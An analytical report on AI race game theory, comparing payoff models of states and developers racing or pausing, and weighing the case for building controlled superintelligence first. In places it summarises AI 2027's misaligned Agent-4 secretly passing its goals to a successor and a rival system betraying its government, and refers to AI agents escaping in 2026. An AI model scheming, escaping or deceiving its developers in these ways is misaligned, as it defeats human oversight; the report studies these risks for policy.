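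*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for its main claim, that developers who fall behind take more risks with safety. In the game it analyses, two companies that always develop safely expect 59 points each. A company that always cuts corners against a safe rival expects 121.6 points if it avoids an accident, but loses everything if it has one. Cutting corners against a safe rival therefore gives a higher expected score until the chance of an accident passes about 51%, even though the reckless company bears the whole loss itself.

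Economists now regard this kind of underinvestment as well established in theory, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a familiar mechanism. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them assume that safety work slows development. That assumption is only partly true, since a company that stops its agent from breaking into other people's servers may also gain customers. The pressure to skimp should be strongest on precautions that customers don't see, such as confining an internal prototype, and internal prototypes caused the worst trouble in 2026.

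### What players do in a simulated race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how people behaved in 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about such a race, between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, in secret if they like. A team that reaches the most advanced AI in the game rolls dice to find out whether that AI is safe. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

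No team in any session delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. The company teams spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but near the end of the game they typically ignored it themselves or tried to get others to pay for it, then rushed to add the missing safety work just before deploying. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, usually at least one defected.

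These results are suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the recollections of three facilitators who helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and only 17 of the 43 sessions have written records. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the race itself is not much of a finding. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when players who waited would have had no other chance to deploy it, and players faced no real consequences if a dice roll led to catastrophe. The in-person sessions took place in Europe, the United States and Singapore, so they are poor evidence of how Chinese officials would act. Still, many of the players deployed the AI even though they worried about AI risk in their working lives.

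### What developers and governments have done

Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a developer tying its caution to its place in the race. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong's formula for the public case, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. It also gives reason to doubt that a frontrunner will use its lead to improve safety, because the exception applies when the lead is small.

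The change shows what the company was prepared to promise, but it is weaker evidence of how much safety work the company did afterwards. Leading firms also paused some training later that year, after incidents involving their own agents. OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as it announced in August, and Anthropic halted its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. Competition evidently leaves firms some room for caution, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing public incident.

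Most of Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so its policy is only indirect evidence about a race between states. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to weaken both regulation and the companies' own precautions. They quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the feedback between the two states is still at an early stage.

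## When slowing down serves each state's own interest

Even when two states frighten each other into taking more risks, each may prefer racing to stopping. A state's preference depends on how its government ranks four outcomes: both states hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Much of the dispute over an agreement is about this ranking.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

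In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and if only one state has them, it can take 2 from its rival. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff.

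| | State 2 refrains | State 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| State 1 builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If State 2 refrains, State 1 gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If State 2 builds, State 1 loses 1 by building and 2 by refraining. State 1 therefore builds in either case, and by the same reasoning so does State 2. Each ends up with −1, when each would have had 0 if both had refrained. A promise to refrain is unreliable because each state would gain by breaking it, even if it were sure that the other would keep its promise.

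In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if it is sure its rival will, but prefers to race if its rival races. There are therefore two equilibria: either both states hold back or both race. Both prefer the first, but they may end up in the second if neither trusts the other.

Distrustful states race in both games, so the fact that the United States and China are speeding up is poor evidence that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace (2026) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "arms race" in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. When she says that going fast may not be in a racer's own interest, people tend to reply that the companies are plainly racing. They are, but that doesn't show that racing is in their interest. The game can also change. *Who's Driving?* (2025) says that AI development may become a prisoner's dilemma if nobody intervenes.

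### Katzke and Futerman's table

Katzke and Futerman say that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and they print a table of payoffs to illustrate it. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the table does not show one. These are State 1's payoffs as printed, and again with the two mixed outcomes exchanged:

| State 1 | State 2 | As printed | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
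| Cooperates | Cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 2 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

In the table as printed, if State 2 defects, State 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. State 1 should therefore cooperate whatever State 2 does, and no trust is needed. That contradicts the definition in the paper's text and its premise that a state dreads being at a rival's mercy. Swapping the two middle figures removes the contradiction, so the table probably either contains a slip or lists the column player first.

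The slip doesn't undermine the argument, but how sure a state must be of its rival depends on the payoffs. In the corrected table, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman say that verification "could be far from perfect", and with these payoffs that is true. But in their example with risks of 10% and 20%, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that China will not build superintelligence. The thresholds differ so much because the table treats a race as almost as bad as surrender, while in the example building first leads to a safe win nine times out of ten.

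Katzke and Futerman argue that states prefer mutual restraint because building superintelligence carries three dangers: a rival may go to war to stop the project, the developer may lose control of the system, and whoever does control it may gain unchecked power at home. For a state that cares only about survival, and would be safe if nobody built superintelligence, any appreciable danger of this kind makes building worse than mutual restraint. The conclusion follows, but most of it is already contained in the premise that states put survival first. The payoff of 10 is an illustration, not a measurement.

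The premise fits some governments better than others. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", which means lasting dominance and goes well beyond survival. The danger of unchecked power at home is a weak deterrent for people who expect to hold that power. It gives American voters a reason to want restraint, but it's much less clear that it gives one to a ruling party that already has no domestic rivals.

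### How dangerous building has to be

The blog post quotes Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety campaigners, who argues that nuclear deterrence is no guide to superintelligence. A state can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused and retaliate if attacked. With superintelligence, Ash says, building and firing are the same act. A state that refrains from building a superintelligence cannot retaliate if its rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

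*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies with a short calculation. Let *V* be the value of winning safely, *D* the harm of a catastrophe and *p* its probability, and count a world where nobody builds as 0. A state that trusts its rival to refrain can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* by building. If *p* is above *V*/(*V* + *D*), that is negative, so the state does better by refraining too, and the game is a trust dilemma. The threshold is 50% only if *D* equals *V*. If *D* is nine times *V*, the threshold is 10%.

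The harm of losing does not appear in this formula, so Ash's fear of defeat cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. Suppose *p* is 10%, catastrophe is 18 times as bad as victory is good, and each side would win half of all races. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should refrain when it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If defeat is three times as bad, the state must be more than 67% confident. If *p* is exactly at the threshold, the state must be certain. The post calls an agreement feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, wherever the game is a trust dilemma, but when *p* is barely above the threshold, a government would need more confidence than any treaty could give it.

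### RAND's case that racing can dominate

The main analysis on the other side is a report for the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They consider two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

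The first country gets a larger prize than the second, and *G* is the difference. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. The two governments agree on all these quantities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first country gets 10, the second gets 2, and *x* is 0.25. State 1's expected payoffs are then as follows:

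| State 1's pace | State 2's pace | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, accelerating is better whatever State 2 does, and both countries end at 5 instead of 6. With a cost of 3, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets 5 instead of 6, so mutual caution also becomes an equilibrium. Accelerating dominates whenever a country's gain from improving its odds, (0.5 − *x*)*G*, is greater than *c*. Here that gain is 2.

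If *c* is larger, the countries are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. To hold back, each country needs enough confidence that the other will too. The confidence required is the gain from accelerating divided by *c*, which is 67% when *c* is 3 and 10% when *c* is 20. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. Both groups accept that a large enough shared danger makes restraint rational, and neither estimates whether the danger is that large.

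The RAND model assumes that one accelerating country causes as much harm as two. A second country therefore always gains by joining in, because it improves its odds of winning the prize without adding to the harm. This makes unilateral restraint look hopeless. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries may be more dangerous than one. If the second country added more than 2 to the harm in the example above, it would do better to stay cautious even while its rival raced.

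The incentives also change if the prize for coming first shrinks, for instance because the second country can copy the winner, or if cutting corners does little for speed. Money earned along the way matters as well. In a second version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and the countries collect returns on ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country commits to one pace at the start, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

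[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)*G* − *c*] < the cautious country's return minus the return from accelerating alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution needs to earn only 0.11 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 1 more. Conversely, with *c* at 3 and a 10% chance per round, an extra return of just over 0.11 from accelerating would be enough to break up mutual caution. Since faster development often brings in customers sooner, interim returns may well favour racing.

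*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts with a bleaker game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in a single round both countries sabotage each other. Destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make matters worse. Root then adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Accumulation might matter because a government that plans one year at a time could overlook how much the risk grows. For example, a 2% chance of disaster per year comes to about 18% over ten years.

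In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If she is right, mutual racing would have a higher payoff than in any of these tables, and governments would have less to gain from an agreement.

### A model with a frontrunner and a laggard

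The games above treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, models a race in which one state can be ahead. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

Each state either races or pauses. The model has four main variables:

- Δ is the capability gap, the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. At Δ = 0 they are level.
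- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. A catastrophe gives both states −*C*, whoever causes it.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more reliably the stronger contender wins.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A pausing state has a safety level of 1. A racing state has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so if it wins, its superintelligence causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. But racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. When σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times, so a state that would have won half the time wins 82% of the time.

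If two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. Above that value, a state will pause if its rival is pausing.

If the rival is racing, a state that also races expects a payoff of 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If it pauses instead, it wins 18% of the time and the rival wins the other 82%, so its expected payoff is about 0.18 − 0.12*C*. Pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9. The threshold is high because pausing alone gives up most of the state's chance of winning but reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

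In general, let *R* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state joins a pause if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *R* − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *R* − 1.

Applying the two formulas to the frontrunner and the laggard gives four thresholds, which divide the possible situations into four regions. When *C* is low, both states race, even though both may dislike the result. This region, called Preemption in the preprint, includes the prisoner's dilemma. At a higher *C*, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. When *C* is very high, both pause. In the remaining region, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

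The formulas give these thresholds:

| State and setting | Joins a pause above | Pauses alone above |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Either of two equals, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Either of two equals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Frontrunner, Δ = 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | any *C* | 1.4 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For the first pair of equals, racing is the only equilibrium when *C* is below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, and between those values the two face a trust dilemma. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds, because each state has less to fear from losing. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because a state then gains less by cutting safety.

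Within the trust dilemma, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint before pausing falls sharply as *C* rises. Each of the first pair of equals would need to be about 79% confident at a *C* of 2, 31% at 4, and 13% at 6.

The last two rows describe a race with a clear frontrunner, who would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. At a *C* of 2, the frontrunner pauses. It still wins 62% of the time against a racing laggard, and it prefers that to a better chance of winning that carries a 15% risk. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A government that holds back because it is ahead would give its rival the same opportunity.

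With a lead of this size there is no trust dilemma. Once *C* passes 3.6, the laggard will join the pause without needing to worry about the frontrunner, which would pause in any case. On these settings, the dilemma disappears when the frontrunner would win more than about 79% of contests on equal terms. The problem is then less mutual trust than persuading the laggard that the danger is large enough. As with Armstrong's model, nobody can convert a lead of several months into a value of Δ.

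### What the model takes for granted

The 15% risk is a judgement, although it draws on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters of this magnitude. They also cite an earlier survey that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, and note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. These figures are about the future of AI in general, so none of them measures how much more dangerous a hurried project is than a careful one, which is what the 15% represents.

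In this model, a more dangerous race gives states more reason to join a pause but much less reason to pause alone, because a larger cut in safety always produces more speed. For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, increasing the risk from racing from 5% to 30% lowers the threshold for joining a pause from about 2.9 to about 0.6, and raises the threshold for pausing alone from about 5.2 to about 21.

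A greater difficulty is that when both states "pause" in the preprint's model, one still wins the race, with perfect safety, and the other still loses. In this report's terms, that is a coordinated slowdown with an ideal result, not a halt. Because one state always wins in the formulas, σ measures luck in the contest, although the preprint presents it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The parameter is the inverse of the decisiveness *m* in the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager.

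To model a real halt, let *h* be the value of a world in which neither state builds superintelligence, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. A state that breaks the halt wins for certain and expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If *h* is 0.5, it keeps to the halt when *C* is above about 2.3. If *h* is above 0.85, it keeps to the halt at any *C*. But with *W* = 1 it never gains by halting alone, however high *C* is, because the rival then wins for certain and the risk of catastrophe stays at 15%. There is no longer any value of *C* at which both states would stop without needing to trust each other.

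This explains how the preprint can favour restraint, as Katzke and Futerman do, while valuing defeat so differently. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a controlled Chinese victory is as bad as extinction. In the preprint's terms, *W* = 1 and *C* = 0. That puts the state well inside the racing region, because a slowdown would leave it with an even chance of defeat. A halt would protect it from both defeat and extinction. If the state cares only about survival, so that *h* is 1, it prefers a halt to racing against a restrained rival, provided it is about 74% confident that the rival will keep to the halt.

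Roussel and colleagues also let each state move only once. Real governments could watch each other and change course, so a state that paused could resume if its rival raced ahead. The researchers treat each state as a single decision-maker, though they acknowledge that an American administration has elections to think about. In their model, the contest ends when one state wins, so a loser that keeps building cannot cause a catastrophe of its own.

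### A rival that does not believe in the danger

Both the RAND report and the preprint assume that the two governments agree about the risk. This is probably their most important assumption for a policy meant to deal with a careless rival, since a government may be careless because it thinks the danger is small.

If each government in the first pair of equals forms its own estimate *r* of the chance that its racing project would end in catastrophe, it will join a pause only when *r* × (1 + *C*) is above about 0.39. When *C* is 4, *r* must be at least 7.8%. A government that puts the risk at 2% would race unless it thought catastrophe more than 18 times as bad as victory was good. One that puts the risk at zero would race whatever the value of *C*.

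Suppose that one government estimates the risk at 15% and the other at 2%, with *C* at 4 for both. The sceptical government races regardless. The worried one would join a pause but won't pause alone until *C* reaches 8.9, so it races too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to produce a race, even when both states want to avoid catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman suggest that governments could build trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational, but the sceptical government in this example is already rational and races because it estimates the risk to be lower.

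Shared concern is not enough either, unless each side knows that the other shares it. At a *C* of 2, a government must be 79% confident that its rival will hold back. If it sees only a 60% chance that the rival takes the danger seriously, and expects it to race otherwise, the government will race even if the rival is in fact just as worried. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that coordination must rest on common knowledge of the risks.

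Roussel and colleagues think opinion is moving in the right direction. They cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction; and the safety institutes that several governments set up from late 2023. This is decent evidence of growing concern among researchers and the public, mostly in Western countries. It's much weaker evidence about governments, and none of it measures *C*. Governments can also reverse policy. Roussel and colleagues count President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a sign of progress, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

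A warning from a rival is unlikely to change a sceptic's mind. In both versions of the RAND game, each country does better when the other is cautious, so even a government that intended to race would want its rival to hear about the dangers. Beijing has good reason to discount an American warning that comes with tighter export controls, and Washington would be equally suspicious of a Chinese one. A warning is more credible if the sender has given something up, for instance by stopping a valuable training run of its own.

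Evidence that a sceptical government can check for itself should be even more persuasive. The escapes of 2026 all involved American developers' models, so a Chinese official could still believe that Chinese companies are in control of theirs. That belief would be harder to maintain if Chinese researchers found the same behaviour in a Chinese model on their own machines. Governments that want to change a rival's mind may therefore do better to share test methods than conclusions, although some tests would also show the rival how to make its models more capable. An accident in one of the rival's laboratories would be the most convincing evidence, but it might come too late.

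Changing the stakes can reduce how far the sceptic has to be persuaded of the risk. If the loser of a safe race could expect to keep its security and share in the benefits, so that *W* fell from 1 to 0.7, a government with a *C* of 4 would join a pause at an estimated risk of 5.4% instead of 7.8%. That threshold would still be too high for the government that puts the risk at 2%.

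## Two alternatives to an agreement: winning first and sabotaging the rival

A government that cannot persuade its rival of the danger could try to build a controlled superintelligence first and use it to deal with whatever the rival builds later. It could also threaten to sabotage the rival's project before the rival finishes it. If either approach worked, the government would not need to convince the rival or rely on promises it does not trust.

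### The case for getting there first

Most advocates of racing fear that the rival will succeed, but a more careful version of their argument assumes that the rival is likely to lose control of its system. It holds that if superintelligence is dangerous, the more cautious developer should build it first. The frontrunner should hurry until its systems are good enough to help with safety research, because slowing down earlier would let the more careless laboratory build superintelligence first. It should then stop and use its lead to learn to control them. Once it has a superintelligence under control, it can prevent the rival from finishing, or contain the rival's system if it escapes.

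Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but set out the considerations in its favour. Safety researchers may need powerful models to study, because results from weak models often do not carry over to strong ones. Powerful models may also do some of the research, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too. And if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a small head start could grow into a large one. Amodei has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*).

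The argument assumes that the frontrunner is the careful side. The United States may currently lead in safety tests and safeguards, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, calls that lead "far from guaranteed", and the agents that escaped in 2026 were American. China could make the same argument about the United States, and if each government thinks it is the careful one, both will hurry.

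### A frontrunner that slows down in time

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, has an ending in which the plan works. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Agent-2, which belongs to the leading American company, OpenBrain. By August the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind and has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend.

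The story then splits in two. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, an oversight committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so the copies cannot easily coordinate, and brings in outside safety experts. They discover that Agent-4 has been trying to give its successor its own goals. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models that are easier to understand, though less capable at first.

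The US government makes up for the delay by moving other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, a step that had been expected to raise OpenBrain's share to about half the world's total. DeepCent keeps going and builds a misaligned system. The Americans bargain with this system rather than defeat it by force. They promise it some of the resources of deep space in return for its cooperation on Earth, with a public treaty between the two governments as cover. The Chinese system then betrays its own government, which later falls.

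The slowdown that gives this ending its name is unilateral. One company slows down while its government strengthens it at the expense of its domestic competitors, and China never slows. In the story, Chinese diplomats had suggested arms control in August, without success.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors said that *AI 2027* was a forecast and not a recommendation. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen and his colleagues from the same group instead call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade. In their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries ban runaway self-improvement, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce that plan to a general audience, describe the endings of *AI 2027* as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. By that description, even the ending in which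 the careful side wins is bad.

### Whether the lead is long enough

A two-month lead may be too short for solving a hard scientific problem, even if the frontrunner's AI does most of the work, because people still have to check the results. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so advocates of racing can argue that two months would yield almost nine years of progress. But humans in the scenario needed several days to double-check one day of work by Agent-4's weaker predecessor. If "several" means five, checking two months of work would take ten months. OpenBrain could use AI to check AI, but it would then depend on the systems whose loyalty it was trying to establish.

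How long a frontrunner can pause before its rival catches up also depends on the rival's speed. In the story, DeepCent works at half of OpenBrain's speed, so it would need about four months to match two months of OpenBrain's progress. Epoch AI estimates the real gap at about seven months. If that gap is roughly stable, the two sides are moving at similar speeds, and a frontrunner's pause could last only about as long as its lead.

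A leading company has less time to slow down than its country does. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario so that two American competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month, which the group thinks is closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026. A company with such a small lead could not stop for long unless its government restrained the others too, so the plan needs a domestic slowdown even if it doesn't need an international one.

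A rival could erase the lead within hours by stealing the model. In the *AI 2027* scenario, thieves use an insider's access to take about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers, in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes, in under two hours. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from doing this. They place the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale and doubt that a few months' work would raise them to level four. Only level five would withstand such a state's best efforts. Theft especially weakens the argument for winning first because it gives a careless rival the careful developer's capabilities without its precautions.

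Advocates can fairly reply that a stolen model does not come with the computers needed to improve it. Six months after the theft, DeepCent is again two months behind and working at half speed. On this account, theft shortens a lead without ending it, provided the frontrunner has much more computing power and secures its next model. A theft during the pause would be a serious problem, because the frontrunner would have no newer model to pull ahead with.

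### Whether the frontrunner spends the lead on safety

Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause is one reason to doubt that a frontrunner would stop in time. Another is that OpenBrain stops in only one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, even though it has the same lead and the same evidence against Agent-4 in both.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the difficulty with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest it has reached. It is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, and testing measures how close the frontier is to the range's limit. But a test result is of little use to a developer that will carry on whatever the result. Much of the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable consists of such tests, so it helps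 only if the developer is willing to stop.

They also argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, it halves the time each generation of AI is available for safety research before a more capable one replaces it. This is a good argument against racing without stopping, but it is weaker against a plan to race first and stop later, because a frontrunner that stopped at the right level could use its best models for safety research for the whole of its lead. That plan depends on recognising the right level. If the developer stopped too early, its models would be too weak to help, and if it stopped too late, they might already be working against it, as Agent-4 was.

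Some of the work is not technical. The dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list include deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, war over who gets it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Legislatures, diplomats and the public would have to deal with much of this, and they would not work 50 times faster just because a laboratory's research did. Technical work would also remain after the first system was under control, because misalignment could first appear in a more powerful successor.

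### Whether a controlled system can contain an uncontrolled one

The frontrunner's system would have some advantages over a rival's escaped one. It would probably have had more time to improve, more computing power and the open support of governments. It could repair weaknesses in networks before the other system found them. Hugging Face stopped hundreds of escaped agents without a superintelligence's help.

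But the escaped system might be running on Chinese machines that Americans could not reach without attacking China. An attacker can also choose among power grids, laboratories and hospitals, all of which a defender has to protect. Precautions may slow the controlled system down too. OpenBrain went back to less capable models so that it could understand them, and an uncontrolled rival would face no such limit.

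Preparation would help. In "Robot Insurgency", a RAND crisis exercise, participants had to respond to an AI threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that they considered the capabilities and resilience built beforehand crucial. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan. A government could do all of this without racing, but one that had put everything into speed might well not have done it.

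The bargain in *AI 2027* avoids a fight, but it requires the American side to know what the Chinese system wants, trust a system that is deceiving its own makers, and be strong enough to enforce the deal later. Gatlen, in a response to the scenario, finds cooperation between American and Chinese AI systems implausible because their power is unequal and negotiating would be difficult. His criticism concerns the race ending, where both parties are misaligned, but unequal power is a problem for the slowdown ending too. A weaker system might accept a stronger one's terms because it had no better choice, but it would have less reason to expect the stronger one to honour them.

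### Whether winning brings dominance

A frontrunner could prevent the danger if winning let it forbid all other projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. They suggest that, on an imagined scale of AI progress, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military power may also depend largely on how many weapons a country can build, and manufacturing is harder to speed up than research. And if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pulling ahead.

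Supporters of racing answer that AI systems improving their own algorithms could quickly give one country a large lead, even if the two countries started only months apart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but reply that dominance requires someone to remain in control of the system, and that control is hardest to keep when progress is fastest.

Doubt about dominance also weakens the fear of losing, because coming second is survivable if the winner cannot subjugate the loser. But then the winner also cannot stop the loser's project, and the careless superintelligence it raced to prevent still arrives a few months later.

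### When the argument succeeds

The invented numbers from the earlier comparison of racing and a slowdown show how much depends on containment. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, a rival's controlled victory as 0.5 and one's own as 0, and the careless rival has a 30% risk of losing control. Suppose the frontrunner spends its lead on safety, cuts its own risk to 2%, and still finishes first with probability *w*. The rival's project then goes ahead unless the frontrunner's system can stop it or contain the result, which happens with probability *k*. The expected loss is

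0.02*w* + 0.98*w* × 0.30(1 − *k*) + 0.65(1 − *w*),

where 0.65 is the loss if the careless rival wins.

| Chance of finishing first | Containment always works | It works half the time | It never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 65% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A slowdown that both sides kept to had an expected loss of about 0.27. Winning first is clearly better than that only if the frontrunner is still very likely to win after spending its lead and containment nearly always works. If the frontrunner spends so much of its lead that the race becomes even, winning first does not beat the slowdown, even with perfect containment. A halt is harder to beat. If a world without superintelligence counts as no loss, a frontrunner in the top left cell should still prefer a halt that had more than about a 78% chance of holding. If containment worked half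 the time, 59% would be enough.

An agreement may not be available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and in 2025 they saw little sign that China had started racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table supports racing more than their conclusion does. After they adjust it for the dangers of a race and the doubts about dominance, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and it is no longer strictly dominant. Yet in this table it never does worse than restraint, and it does better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Their case for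 restraint therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state should hold back once it was more than 50% confident that its rival would. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the result here depends on the tie between mutual restraint and racing alone.

### How a bid for dominance invites attack

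Katzke and Futerman argue that a state which expected to lose the race might attack rather than keep building. If superintelligence would make its nuclear deterrent useless, the state would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the project was complete, because afterwards its threats would no longer deter the United States.

Katzke and Futerman expect any attack to be limited, because an all-out war would be as bad as losing the race. The attacker might use cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It would be betting that the United States, which also wants to avoid nuclear war, would not retaliate with full force. China's official policy of not using nuclear weapons first does not rule out a conventional strike. Katzke and Futerman think that having non-nuclear options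 may make an attack more likely, since a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke full retaliation.

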